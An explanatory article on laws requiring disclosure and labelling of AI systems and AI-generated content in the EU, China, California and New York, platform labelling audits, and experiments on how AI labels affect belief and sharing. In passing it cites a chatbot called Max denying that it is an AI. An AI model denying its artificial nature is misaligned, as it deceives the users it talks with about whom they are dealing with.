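Article 50 of the EU's AI Act applies well beyond commerce. It requires providers to let people know they are dealing with AI, whatever the system is for and whatever its operator intends. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026) explain how the Commission reads this duty. They aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but they are meant to guide the authorities that enforce it.

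The duty covers two-way exchanges, including those the AI starts. It doesn't apply when an employee uses AI to help write replies, reviews them properly and sends them, because the customer is then dealing with the employee. A company can't avoid the duty merely by showing that a human could have stepped in.

Providers can choose the form of the notice, but the European Commission lists several that are not enough on their own. A company can't rely on its terms and conditions, or on a watermark that users can't perceive. Calling the system an "assistant" is too vague, since humans can be assistants. "Services on this website use AI" doesn't make clear whether the service a customer is talking to is one of them, and "this system uses LLMs" doesn't explain that the other party is artificial. On the phone, a distinctive tone may support a spoken statement but can't replace it.

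One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough. The Commission expects periodic reminders in riskier settings, such as when a system gives financial or health advice, deals with children, or might lead users to become emotionally attached. It is also wary of repeating notices so often that people stop noticing them. The system must also disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks what it is or seems likely to be confused about it. Under this reading, Max's denial would breach the Act even with Meta's notice on the screen.

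Providers need not give notice if it is already obvious that the system is AI. To use this exception, a provider must first work out who is likely to encounter the system, including people outside its target market. It must then consider what would be obvious to an average member of that audience, applying the average-consumer standard from EU consumer law. The exception applies only if that person would have almost no doubt that the system is AI. It isn't enough that most people know chatbots exist, because they may not recognise one when they encounter it.

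The examples in the guidelines show that this exemption is narrow. It covers a coding assistant available only to professional developers and characters in a single-player video game where no other human can take part, but not a helpdesk chatbot or a robot pet that closely resembles a real animal. A provider whose system is open to the general public will seldom qualify, since the public includes children and people who know little about AI.

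Under the guidelines, AI agents that deal with people while carrying out tasks, such as booking a restaurant by phone or negotiating a contract, must disclose both that they are AI and whom they are acting for. Providers often can't tell in advance whether an agent will talk to a person, in which case they must build it to identify itself wherever that is reasonably likely. Article 50 itself requires only that people be informed they are dealing with AI. The European Commission bases the duty to disclose whom the agent represents on the need for accountability, and a court might find that this duty goes beyond the article's text.

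Under another exception, police can use an undercover AI agent without disclosing that it is AI if a law authorises this and protects other people's rights. But a chatbot that the public can use to report crimes must still identify itself as AI.

### Machine-readable marks

Article 50 also requires providers to put a machine-readable mark on the text, images, audio and video their systems generate, and to make available a way to detect it. The guidelines exempt ordinary editing, such as correcting grammar or removing red-eye, but replacing a face or synthesising speech in a particular person's voice requires a mark. The duty does not cover source code or very short outputs, such as image captions.

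Marks must be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable as far as technically feasible. A robust mark should still be detectable after common alterations and deliberate attacks. Interoperability means that people shouldn't need to know which company's system made an image to check it. These standards depend on the state of the art, so providers need not use experimental techniques but must update their marks as better techniques mature.

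A voluntary code of practice gives companies a recognised way to comply. Its final version appeared in June 2026, and the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) reports that about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. Since no single technique meets the Act's requirements, signatories normally have to use at least two, such as digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. A screenshot strips the metadata but may leave the watermark intact. Free-form text can't carry metadata, so it needs only one technique, and passages under 200 tokens (roughly 150 words), which include most chat messages and social media posts, don't need a watermark.

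Signatories must offer a detector, usually free of charge. They don't yet have to identify AI content whose marks someone has removed, because the available tools aren't good enough. Companies that don't sign must show that their own measures are adequate and can expect more questions from regulators.

Publishing a system as open source doesn't exempt it from Article 50. The guidelines exempt people who release only a component, such as a model that isn't a complete AI system, but encourage them to build in marks. This exemption could matter for impersonation because someone with the right skills may be able to assemble a voice-cloning tool from free components without any other company being responsible for marking its output.

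### Visible labels on deepfakes

Deployers, who use AI systems professionally, can't rely on the provider's machine-readable mark to label a deepfake, because viewers must be able to recognise it without a special tool.

The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video that resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The European Commission reads "existing" broadly enough to include things that could plausibly exist. On this reading, the definition covers a realistic but invented spokesman and an AI image that makes a product look better than it really is, but not mice arguing about cheese, which could not plausibly exist. The labelling duty would then apply to invented people as well as copies of real ones, though a court could give "existing" its ordinary meaning.

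Intent doesn't matter under the guidelines. For chatbots, the test is what would be obvious to an average member of the likely audience. For deepfakes, it may be enough that the content would mislead one foreseeable part of the audience, such as children or older people. Deployers don't have to anticipate every repost, so if they publish a video only to subscribers, they can judge it by how subscribers would see it.

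People must get the label no later than their first exposure to the content. If they are likely to join partway through, as with a radio programme, the deployer should repeat the label where possible. Under the guidelines, a notice isn't clear if people can easily miss it in normal conditions. According to Paul, Weiss, the code of practice requires labels that people can recognise immediately, without clicking on anything, and a spoken disclaimer for audio-only content. The Commission has designed icons that distinguish fully generated content from content that AI has only modified.

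The Act's definition of a deepfake leaves out text, so an invented press release from a senator could escape the deepfake rule. Deployers must label AI text only if they publish it to inform the public on a matter of public interest. Even then, they are exempt if a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The publisher of the invented press release couldn't honestly claim this exemption, because the guidelines require the reviewer to check the facts.

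Art and satire get a lighter disclosure rule. A film-maker who uses AI to make an actor look younger must still disclose it, but may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the film. To qualify, a work must be evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or similar, which depends on its style, where it appears and what the audience expects. Under the guidelines, a doctored image of a politician in a scene clearly meant to mock his policies qualifies, but a teleshopping video in which simulated customers demonstrate a product does not.

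A work that is both humorous and informative counts as informative and needs the ordinary label. A campaign video that mocks an opponent but is presented as a report of what he said would probably fall into this group. This rule seems sensible because viewers may laugh at such a video and still believe the quotation.

### Personal use

Article 50 doesn't require people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes to label anything. The European Commission applies this even to deepfakes that individuals spread on social media. A pupil who posts a fake video of his head teacher doesn't have to label it, however many people watch, though he may well be breaking other laws. The social media company isn't a deployer either if it only distributes the video. The guidelines strongly encourage platforms to preserve marks and labels, and the Digital Services Act places separate duties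 on the largest platforms.

The provider of the tool that the pupil used must still put a machine-readable mark in the file. For a large class of deepfakes, Article 50 therefore does not guarantee viewers a visible label, only a hidden mark that they or the platform could check. The drafters may have had good reason to exempt family Christmas cards, but the exemption depends on the maker's purpose, not the size of the audience.

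Anyone who regularly earns money from an activity is acting professionally, so an influencer who makes deepfakes for a living has to label them. The same duty seems to apply to a swindler who clones voices for a living, but a labelling duty can do little about people who already intend to break the law.

### Dates and fines

The duties to identify chatbots and label deepfakes have applied without a grace period since Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026. The only grace period in the guidelines covered marking and detection. It applied to providers of generative systems that were already on the market and ended on 2 December 2026. The code of practice gives providers until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together, according to Paul, Weiss.

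Deployers don't have to label deepfakes they made before 2 August. For text on matters of public interest, the publication date also counts, so a company that generated an article in July but published it in September had to label it unless the editorial exemption applied.

Breaches carry fines of up to €15 million or, for companies, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two limits applies. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the authorities.

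### Compliance does not make content lawful

A company that satisfies Article 50 may still be breaking the law. According to paragraph 25 of the European Commission guidelines, compliance doesn't indicate that a system or its output is lawful, even under the AI Act. For example, an employer could meet the duty of disclosure by telling all its staff that software is reading their emotions from their faces, but the Act generally prohibits emotion recognition at work.

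Paragraph 129 applies the same principle to deepfakes of real people. A deployer who labels one must still respect the person's rights over their image and voice. The label also doesn't permit content that is unlawful for another reason, such as misleading advertising, child sexual abuse material or intimate images made without consent. A separate EU ban on intimate deepfakes also addresses the last of these. Under another paragraph, hosting companies that receive a complaint about a labelled deepfake should decide whether it is illegal solely under the rules that govern the content, regardless of the label.

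Article 50 adds a labeling duty to whatever the law already required, so in Europe the company that advertised a sleep supplement with a singer's cloned voice might need her permission as well as a label, depending on national law. Campaigns that treat a label as permission, a practice Sarah Kreps described, would be misreading Article 50.

### China, California and New York

China makes more people responsible for labels than the EU does. Its Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since 1 September 2025, require AI services to put metadata in the files they generate and to add a visible or audible label to content that could confuse the public, including synthetic voices and swapped faces. People who post AI content must declare it, with no general exemption for personal use. A pupil who posted a fake video of his head teacher would have to label it in China but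 not in the EU.

Chinese platforms must also check whether content was made by AI. If a file's metadata shows that it was, the platform tells viewers so. If there is no such metadata but the user declares the content as AI, the platform says that it may be artificial. If the platform finds signs of AI, it labels the content as suspected AI. This can catch unlabelled files that Article 50 would miss, but it also allows a platform to cast doubt on a genuine recording. A service can leave the visible label off a file if the user requests this and accepts responsibility for labelling it, but the service must keep a record for at least six months. The measures set no fines and leave punishment to other laws.

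California, by contrast, dropped its visible-label requirement after about two months. From 2 August 2026, its AI Transparency Act required generative AI companies with more than a million monthly users to offer people the option of a visible label on images, video and audio, and to embed a hidden one. An amendment that took effect immediately on 30 September removed the visible option and the million-user threshold. CalMatters' *SB 1000* (2026) reproduces the lawmakers' reasoning that conflicting visible and hidden information would undermine trust.

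The California AI Transparency Act now requires any company that offers the public in California a generative AI system to embed a mark in the system's output identifying the company, the system and the time of creation. The mark must be very hard to remove, as far as this is technically feasible, and the company must provide a free tool for detecting it. If the company learns that a business licensing its system has disabled the marks, it has 72 hours to end the licence or send a formal notice demanding compliance. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* notes that the marking duties don't cover text.

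A 2025 amendment requires large platforms to detect standard provenance data and show it to users, so viewers don't have to upload a video to a verification tool to see it, according to CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025). An analysis of the California Legislature's *SB 1000* gives the penalty under the existing Act as $5,000 per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation.

New York's law on synthetic performers, in force since June 2026, is much narrower. Anyone who produces an advertisement and actually knows that it contains a synthetic performer must disclose this conspicuously. The fine is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. The law exempts audio advertisements, and advertisements for films, games and similar works if they use the performer in the same way as the work itself. California passed its own version, SB 1050, in September 2026. Frankfurt Kurnit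 notes that the California law covers only prominent uses but includes voiceovers, and that the state enforces it through existing false advertising law.

| Law | Who must act | What they must do | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers and professional deployers | Identify chatbots, embed marks in AI content, visibly label deepfakes and some text | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
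| China's labelling measures | AI services, platforms and people who post | Embed metadata, show labels, declare AI content | Set by other laws |
| California AI Transparency Act | Providers of public generative AI systems; large platforms | Embed marks in images, video and audio and offer a free checking tool; platforms show the data | $5,000 per violation per day before the September 2026 amendment |
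| California SB 1050 | Advertisers | Disclose prominent synthetic performers | Existing false advertising law |
| New York synthetic performer law | Producers of advertisements | Disclose synthetic performers, except in audio advertisements | $1,000, then $5,000 |

Both advertising laws define a synthetic performer as one whom viewers can't identify as a particular real person. They would apply to an invented woman who praises the sleep supplement on video, but not to the clone of the famous singer. California covers the clone in another September 2026 law, SB 1111, which Frankfurt Kurnit also describes. It extends the right of publicity to realistic digital replicas of a person's voice or likeness, and applies the state's false impersonation laws to some uses of them. An advertiser in California can use an invented performer if it discloses that the performer is synthetic, but needs permission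 to use a replica of a real person.

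## How often does a label reach the viewer?

The EU, China and California all require AI companies to mark what their systems generate, but viewers see a label only if the mark survives and someone acts on it. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling et al., 2025) traces a clip of what looked like a nuclear explosion to a YouTube channel that specialises in AI explosions, which had posted it with a label and a disclosure in the description. Someone then reposted it on TikTok without a label, as real footage from Iran, and it appeared among the top 30 search results for "#trump".

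### From the generator to the repost

The first chance to mark a video comes when an AI tool generates it. The tool can attach signed metadata in the format of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The signature reveals whether anyone has tampered with the metadata. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) stress that a valid signature doesn't prove that the content is true. Viewers still have to decide whether to trust the signer.

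The tool can also add an invisible watermark. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (Susser, Thickstun and Vidan, 2026) explains that a detector looks for the watermark with a statistical test that measures how unlikely the pattern would be in an unmarked file. Watermarking works only if the company running the AI system cooperates. Someone who runs a model on their own computer may produce a video with no watermark.

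When the maker uploads the video, the platform can read the mark and add a label. But the metadata may already be gone, because converting a video or recording it from a screen creates a new file. The platform also has to check for the kind of mark the tool used. If it finds no mark, it depends on the maker to declare that the video was made with AI.

*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, notes that social media platforms routinely strip metadata on upload. The platform where a video is posted still displays its own label beside the post, but that label usually isn't part of the video. Someone who downloads the video gets it without the label and often without the metadata. If they repost it elsewhere, the next platform can only look for a watermark or rely on them to disclose that the video is AI-generated.

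| Type of mark | What it usually survives | How it gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Visible mark in the picture | Uploading, downloading and screen recording | Someone reposts only part of the picture |
| Signed metadata | Copying the original file | Platforms strip it; screenshots and conversion leave it behind |
| Invisible watermark | Compression and other common edits | Heavy alteration or a deliberate attack |

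Invisible watermarks can be very durable. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* reports that Google's SynthID watermark for images survives common edits over 99% of the time. Stable Signature, another image watermark, survives over 90% of the time even after cropping removes 90% of the picture. According to the survey, however, no watermark is secure against a determined attacker who has full access to the system behind it.

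### The platforms' duty

The AI Act's exemption for personal use leaves much of the labelling in the EU to platforms. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) suggest that this exemption could cover a large share of social media users.

The platforms' responsibility comes from the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online services. A platform with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks its service creates, such as harm to elections, public security or fundamental rights, and then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce them. One such measure, listed in Article 35(1)(k), is to make deepfakes "distinguishable through prominent markings" and give users an easy way to declare them. The wording closely resembles the AI Act's definition of a deepfake but also covers fakes made without AI.

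Labelling is only one option on the list, so a platform that doesn't label deepfakes could argue that it reduces the risk in other ways, such as by removing them. That argument is harder to make because the European Commission's election guidelines recommend clear labels, and Instagram, TikTok and YouTube have signed a code of conduct that commits them to detect deceptive AI content and warn users about it. But neither the Act nor this guidance specifies what a label should look like or how platforms should find the content.

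*Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that 18 of 40 platforms had their own rules on disclosing or labelling AI content, and 13 of those described how they detect it. When Rijsbosch and colleagues compared four platforms in August 2026, Instagram required creators to label realistic AI video and audio but not images. TikTok accepted a clear caption or sticker in place of its own label. X banned some kinds of synthetic media but didn't require creators to label any.

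### The September 2026 audit

Rijsbosch and colleagues tested how Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube label AI content in practice. They asked ten popular AI tools for a hyperrealistic image and video of a person walking down the street. Some tools could make only one of the two, so this produced 17 files. They posted the files from an empty account on 21 September and checked them after 24 hours.

The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%. Instagram labelled 14 of 17, TikTok 10 of 17 and X 7 of 17. YouTube, where the researchers could test only videos, labelled 5 of 8. The two files from a tool called Luma had only a visible watermark, although the paper's abstract describes the uploads as carrying standard AI signals. Without those files, the platforms labelled 34 of 52 uploads, or 65%.

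The failures follow no obvious pattern. All four platforms labelled everything from Google's Gemini. TikTok labelled neither of OpenAI's files, and YouTube didn't label OpenAI's video, although these files carried C2PA metadata. But YouTube did label Luma's video, perhaps because of a detection system it introduced in May 2026 that doesn't rely only on marks.

The researchers then downloaded the posts where they could. Most of the original marks were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools could read. Only TikTok consistently added metadata recording its label to the downloaded file, an obvious improvement that the other platforms could also make.

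The second part of the audit examined what ordinary users might see. In late August, the researchers used new accounts to search for 20 keywords. They chose 15 for their connection to systemic risks, such as "war", "trump" and "migrants", and five for their connection to AI, such as "deepfake". After removing duplicates, older posts and some posts with several images, they had 10,722 posts.

Three of the study's authors annotated a random sample of 500 posts, 400 found with risk keywords and 100 with AI keywords. They followed the European Commission's guidelines on deepfakes and imagined a viewer with limited digital skills who watches once at normal speed. They classed 177 posts as wholly or partly generated or manipulated, and 75 of these as deepfakes. Of the 43 deepfakes found with risk keywords, 14 (33%) had a label. The deepfakes with available view counts had a median of 160,000 views.

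The abstract calls these labels "platform-applied", but the 33% seems to include labels that creators set with the platform's own tool. On X and YouTube the researchers couldn't tell who had applied a label. Platforms may therefore have caught fewer than a third of the deepfakes by themselves.

The 33% leaves out disclosures creators make in other ways, such as text in the picture or a hashtag in the caption. Including them would probably change little. Among the deepfakes from the risk keywords, the researchers found only one caption that mentioned AI. In the wider sample, 31 of 141 AI-generated or 3D-rendered posts had a visible AI mark in the picture, but 25 of the 31 also had a label or a mention in the caption. On 14 of them the only mark was a small Gemini symbol in the corner, which many viewers wouldn't recognise.

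The figure also leaves out fakes that platforms had removed before the researchers searched. In the EU's public database of moderation decisions, Instagram reported removing or demoting 99.97% of the content it had tagged as synthetic media. The database has no separate category for labels, so it doesn't show what share of deepfakes Instagram labels and what share it removes.

The sample included only 43 deepfakes, so sampling error means the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 47%. The keywords and the platforms' recommendation systems also influenced which posts the researchers saw, so the result doesn't describe the platforms as a whole. In the main round of annotation, pairs of annotators initially disagreed about whether a post was a deepfake for about one post in six. They also required clear signs before classing a post as artificial, so they may have missed the most convincing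 fakes. Five posts where they had found no clear signs of AI turned out to have an AI label.

The researchers' definition also includes realistic but invented people and events, so the labelling rate for impersonation of particular people could be higher or lower than 33%.

### Is coverage improving?

The online publication Indicator ran a similar upload test in October 2025. It published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on five platforms, which labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools.

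Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved. The September results look better still.

| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 82% |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% |
| YouTube | About half | 63% |
| X | Not tested | 41% |
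| LinkedIn and Pinterest | 67% each | Not tested |

Part of the gain may come from the choice of files. Indicator's March test used tools from three companies and far more content than the September test, in which a single file could move YouTube's rate by more than 12 percentage points. Progress has also been uneven. According to the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, YouTube labelled all the OpenAI content in the March test, but it missed the one OpenAI video in September. Still, the rise on Instagram is too large to be due to chance, though the mix of tools may explain some of it.

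There is less evidence that labelling has improved for the content people come across. Stanusch and colleagues at the research group AI Forensics found in June 2025 that creators or platforms had disclosed about half of the AI content in TikTok's search results. On Instagram they found only 13 AI posts, three of them labelled. AI Forensics' *Agentic AI Accounts* followed 354 TikTok accounts that specialise in mass-producing AI content. In August and September 2025, 55% of their AI posts had no label or disclosure. TikTok had labelled 1.38%, and creators had supplied nearly all the other disclosures.

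A year later, Rijsbosch and colleagues found that creators had applied only 37% of the AI labels on TikTok. The two samples differ, but the change is large enough to suggest that TikTok now applies a much larger share of the labels itself. In their annotated sample, 58% of AI content had a label or a visible mark, slightly more than the half that AI Forensics found. But the sample included posts from searches for words like "aigenerated", whose creators have little reason to hide their use of AI. For AI content from the risk keywords, the rate was 20% to 50%, depending on the platform.

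Political parties don't always label their own AI content. AI Forensics' *Artificial Elections 2.0* (2026) examined what French parties posted before the March 2026 municipal elections. Most of their AI content had no label, even where a watermark such as SynthID was still present.

Platforms have become better at labelling files that arrive with a mark, but it is much less clear whether they label more of the deepfakes likely to do harm. The AI Act's grace period for marking ended after the last of these audits, so more files should now carry marks. That may not raise the labelling rate much for popular tools, since 15 of the 17 files in the September test already had a mark.

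### Why creators avoid labels

Creators have reason to fear that a label will lose them an audience. Carney, Riveros and Tully (2026), in *Made with AI*, analysed TikTok posts after the platform introduced its disclosure policy and ran eight experiments. The newsletter Science Says, in *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement*, reports that the analysis covered over 1.1 million posts and that disclosure reduced likes by 7 to 8%. The experiments suggest that people feel less connected to a creator they think made less effort. The penalty disappeared when participants believed that the AI tool took effort to use.

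Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer (2026), in *AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media*, measured larger effects in two online experiments with 325 and 371 participants, who saw Instagram profiles with content labelled as human-created, AI-enhanced or AI-generated. According to Sørensen, in *AI labels reduce social media engagement*, the AI-generated label lowered emotional engagement by about 46 percentage points for posts meant to stir feelings and about 27 for informative posts. The AI-enhanced label lowered it by about 24 and 13 points. These drops are probably smaller in a real feed, where many people never notice the label.

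AI Forensics found no relevant correlation between labels and reach among the TikTok accounts it followed. This doesn't necessarily contradict the other studies. If labels reduce engagement by weakening the bond between viewer and creator, they should have much less effect on an anonymous account that mass-produces AI videos than on a travel influencer whose followers feel they know her.

A label can also make a small use of AI look like a large one. For *Unspectacular Feed*, LeeYouk and Karahalios (2026) interviewed a creator of finance posts who used AI to extend magazine images to fit the layout. The creator didn't disclose this, fearing that viewers would assume the whole post was AI-generated and scroll past.

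When platforms give AI content less exposure, creators who expect to lose viewers by disclosing their use of AI have another reason not to disclose it. Compare the Cloud's *Seven Major Platforms Have Independently Moved to Demote AI-Generated Content* reports that Snapchat stopped recommending wholly AI-generated videos in its Spotlight feed in August 2026, and that LinkedIn has begun to recommend low-quality AI posts less. These policies may still improve people's feeds.

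*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) treats disclosure as a strategic choice in which creators weigh the audience's reaction against the platform's likely response. The behaviour of the TikTok accounts fits that description. Only 10% of their creators labelled their AI posts consistently, and about 30% never did. Someone trying to pass off a fake explosion as news would not label it, because a label would defeat the purpose.

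Platforms also benefit from engagement, so they have a motive to keep labels discreet. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that all the AI labels on TikTok and X were directly visible, but only 82% of YouTube's and 60% of Instagram's were. Users had to open the post's description to find the others. Wessel told Sørensen that, by Meta's own figures, only about 0.006% of users had engaged with its AI labels, though others may have read them without clicking.

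### Could better standards close the gap?

Some experts think platforms could fix much of this quickly. Brendan Quinn, the IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that platforms have the talent to implement C2PA "tomorrow" and lack only the will. The September uploads give him some support, because four rival platforms that can label everything from Gemini can presumably learn to recognise marks from other large companies. TikTok has also shown that a platform can attach its label to a downloaded file.

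Legislators could require platforms to check for every standard mark, show the result on the picture and preserve the mark in downloads. California already requires some of this from large platforms, while the EU only recommends keeping labels. If YouTube had preserved a mark in the explosion clip and TikTok had read it, TikTok viewers would probably have seen a label, unless whoever reposted the clip had deliberately removed the mark.

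Labels would reach viewers more reliably if files carried both metadata and a watermark. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) describes how a watermark can reconnect a file to a fuller record stored elsewhere. A platform that received a video without metadata could use the watermark to look up how the video was made. Young and colleagues also recommend combining the two, because a platform can check the recovered record's signature.

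But wider use of marks would also allow new kinds of abuse. Young and colleagues warn that attackers could make real footage appear synthetic or synthetic footage real. They therefore advise platforms to show the public only high-confidence results. This would prevent some false accusations but leave more AI content unlabelled. YouTube compromises by letting creators remove labels that come from its internal detector, but not those based on more reliable signals.

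Better standards also can't mark the output of tools whose makers refuse to take part. Treating any video without metadata as suspect would make it pointless to remove the metadata, but Susser and colleagues point out that genuine videos would then need metadata too. Viewers might disbelieve a real video of an explosion because the old phone that filmed it didn't add a signature. Young and colleagues don't think metadata from a conventional offline camera can support high confidence unless manufacturers build secure hardware into the camera.

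How much a retention duty would achieve depends on why platforms miss so many deepfakes. In the September audit, 29 of the 43 deepfakes from the risk keywords had no label, and the researchers couldn't see whether those files had a readable mark at upload. If most of them did, platforms could label many more deepfakes by reading and preserving the marks. If the makers had removed the marks or used tools that don't add any, a retention duty would make little difference.

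## Does a label change what people believe and do?

In experiments, AI labels clearly change what people think about where an image came from, and they usually weaken belief in the claim a little. They have much less effect on opinions about policy, and their effect on sharing is inconsistent. For example, suppose a post has an AI-generated picture of a flooded ward and the caption "City hospital evacuated overnight". A viewer who reads the label may accept that the picture isn't a photograph but still believe that the hospital flooded. She may also come to favour spending more on flood defences, or forward the post because it alarmed her.

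### Spotting fakes without a label

Without a label, most people can't tell whether an image is AI-generated. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, asked 165 people to tell photographs from AI-generated images. They were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Pavão chose difficult images, so people may do better with the cruder fakes they come across.

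A general warning doesn't help much either. In an early experiment, *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023) showed 1,093 people in the UK five clips of the actor Tom Cruise. Without a warning, 32.9% of those whose set included a deepfake noticed something out of the ordinary, compared with 34.1% of those who saw only real clips. The researchers told another group that at least one of the five clips was fake. Only 21.6% of this group picked the deepfake alone, and nearly half picked more than one clip.

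Lewis and colleagues use a simple model to explain why such warnings can backfire. Let π be the share of videos that are fake, *f* the share of fakes that viewers recognise, and *r* the share of real videos that they accept as real. The probability that a video they suspect is in fact fake is then

*f*π / (*f*π + (1 − *r*)(1 − π))

If 5% of videos are fake and viewers judge both real and fake ones correctly 60% of the time, only about 7.3% of the videos they suspect will be fake. Suppose a warning makes them more alert, so that they catch 80% of the fakes but accept only 40% of the real videos. They will then suspect far more videos, and the share of those that are fake will fall slightly, to about 6.6%.

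A label on a particular video avoids this problem because viewers no longer have to guess which one is fake, though they must trust whoever applied the label.

### How much labels reduce belief

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) is the largest published comparison of label wordings. In two experiments in late 2023, 7,579 Americans each saw one post containing an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. The post had no label, a label about how the image was made, such as "AI-Generated", a label about its potential to mislead, or a label that combined the two. After an unrelated task, participants rated how much they believed the post's main claim.

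Labels reduced belief by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. If ratings follow a bell curve, a drop of 0.25 means the typical viewer of a labelled post was more sceptical than about 60% of the people who saw it unlabelled, compared with 50% if labels had no effect. The authors call these effects modest.

The label's wording made some difference. In the first experiment, "AI-Generated" reduced belief by 0.14 standard deviations and "Manipulated" by 0.27. "False" reduced it by 0.23, but the gap between that and "AI-Generated" could be due to chance. In the second experiment, a label saying that the image was AI-generated and could mislead people reduced belief by 0.34, which was no more than the sum of the two messages' separate effects.

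Stronger wording also takes more work to apply. A platform can label a file "AI-generated" automatically if it finds a watermark, but someone has to check the facts before the platform can call a post misleading. The disclosure laws in the EU, China and California are based only on how content was made, so they mandate the kind of label that had the weakest effect in the first experiment.

People treat a label about where content came from as a hint about whether it is true. In experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues, participants said that every label, including "AI-Generated", helped them at least somewhat to judge whether the content was true. That inference worked in these experiments because every image was misleading.

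The look and position of a label matter less than one might expect. Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Synthetic Content*, tested ten designs on 911 participants, varying the tone, icon, position and amount of detail. All ten strengthened participants' belief that an image was made or edited with AI. The words "Made with AI" at the bottom of the image produced the strongest belief, averaging 3.5 on a five-point scale. But participants most trusted a label above the image that described its provenance in detail. *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025), an experiment with 105 people, found that more detail made a label seem more transparent but didn't change how people engaged with the image.

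### Opinions about policy

Labels seem to have little effect on whether an argument persuades people. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues tested this in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. They asked 1,601 Americans for their views on one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, before and after reading a message in favour of it written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

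The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale across all three groups. Support rose by 0.11 points more with the AI label than without a label, a difference well within the range of chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from −1.73 to 1.96 points, so the result is consistent with a label that removes up to about a sixth of the persuasive effect, but not with one that removes half. Of the participants who saw the label, 94.6% believed it, so the small difference can't be explained by people overlooking or doubting it.

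Gallegos and colleagues chose policies on which few people had firm views, which should have made any effect of the label easier to detect. They also asked the model for messages based on evidence and expert opinion, which readers can assess without knowing the author. They expect a label to weaken personal, human-sounding appeals more. For example, if an AI system writes a plea for hospital funding in the voice of a nurse coming off a night shift, readers who see the label no longer have a reason to believe the shift happened.

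Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, found that readers can trust a labelled text less without changing their minds about the policy it describes. Their sample is unusually good because they drew 3,861 adults at random from British postal addresses, whereas most experiments of this kind rely on volunteers from online panels. Participants read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, it ended with the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence".

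The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, or about 4% of the scale's range. Interest in learning more about the policy fell by about 3% of its range. Support for basic income and concern about online misinformation in general didn't change measurably. Wang and colleagues suggest that support for a policy rests on settled political views that one article rarely changes, with or without a label. The lack of change in support could also mean that the article had no persuasive effect for a label to reduce. Gallegos and colleagues avoided that ambiguity by measuring opinions before and after.

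### Sharing

In experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues, the "AI-Generated" label weakened belief but had no clear effect on people's stated willingness to share, like or comment. This may be because people sometimes share a post that is funny or makes them angry without caring much whether it is real. Gamage and colleagues also found no effect on liking, commenting or sharing. In the first Wittenberg experiment, however, labels that didn't mention AI, such as "Manipulated" and "False", did make people less willing to share.

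Results for news are different. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that the label made people less willing to share headlines, based on two experiments with 4,976 people in the US and UK. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found the same for political news posts with AI-generated images, in two experiments with 11,044 people. People may care more about accuracy when they share news than when they share a striking picture.

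| Experiment | What people saw | Belief | Opinion about policy | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wittenberg and colleagues, first experiment | A misleading image labelled "AI-Generated" | Down 0.14 standard deviations | Not tested | No clear change |
| Gallegos and colleagues | A policy argument | No clear change in perceived accuracy | No clear change | No clear change |
| Wang and colleagues | A news article about a policy | Perceived accuracy down 4% of the scale | No clear change | Not tested |
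| Altay and Gilardi | News headlines | Perceived accuracy down | Not tested | Down |

Gamage and colleagues found no clear change, but with roughly 80 people in each group, their study could have missed a drop as small as the one Carney and colleagues found in likes on TikTok.

### True posts lose credibility

A label can make people doubt true claims as well as false ones. *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, by Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, tested this in a survey of 1,354 people, half from the US and half from the EU. Each participant judged 24 posts. Half of the posts made true claims and half made false ones, and each half included both AI-generated and human-made images. One group saw no labels, and another saw a correct label on every AI-generated image. In the third group, a third of the posts were wrongly labelled or wrongly left without a label.

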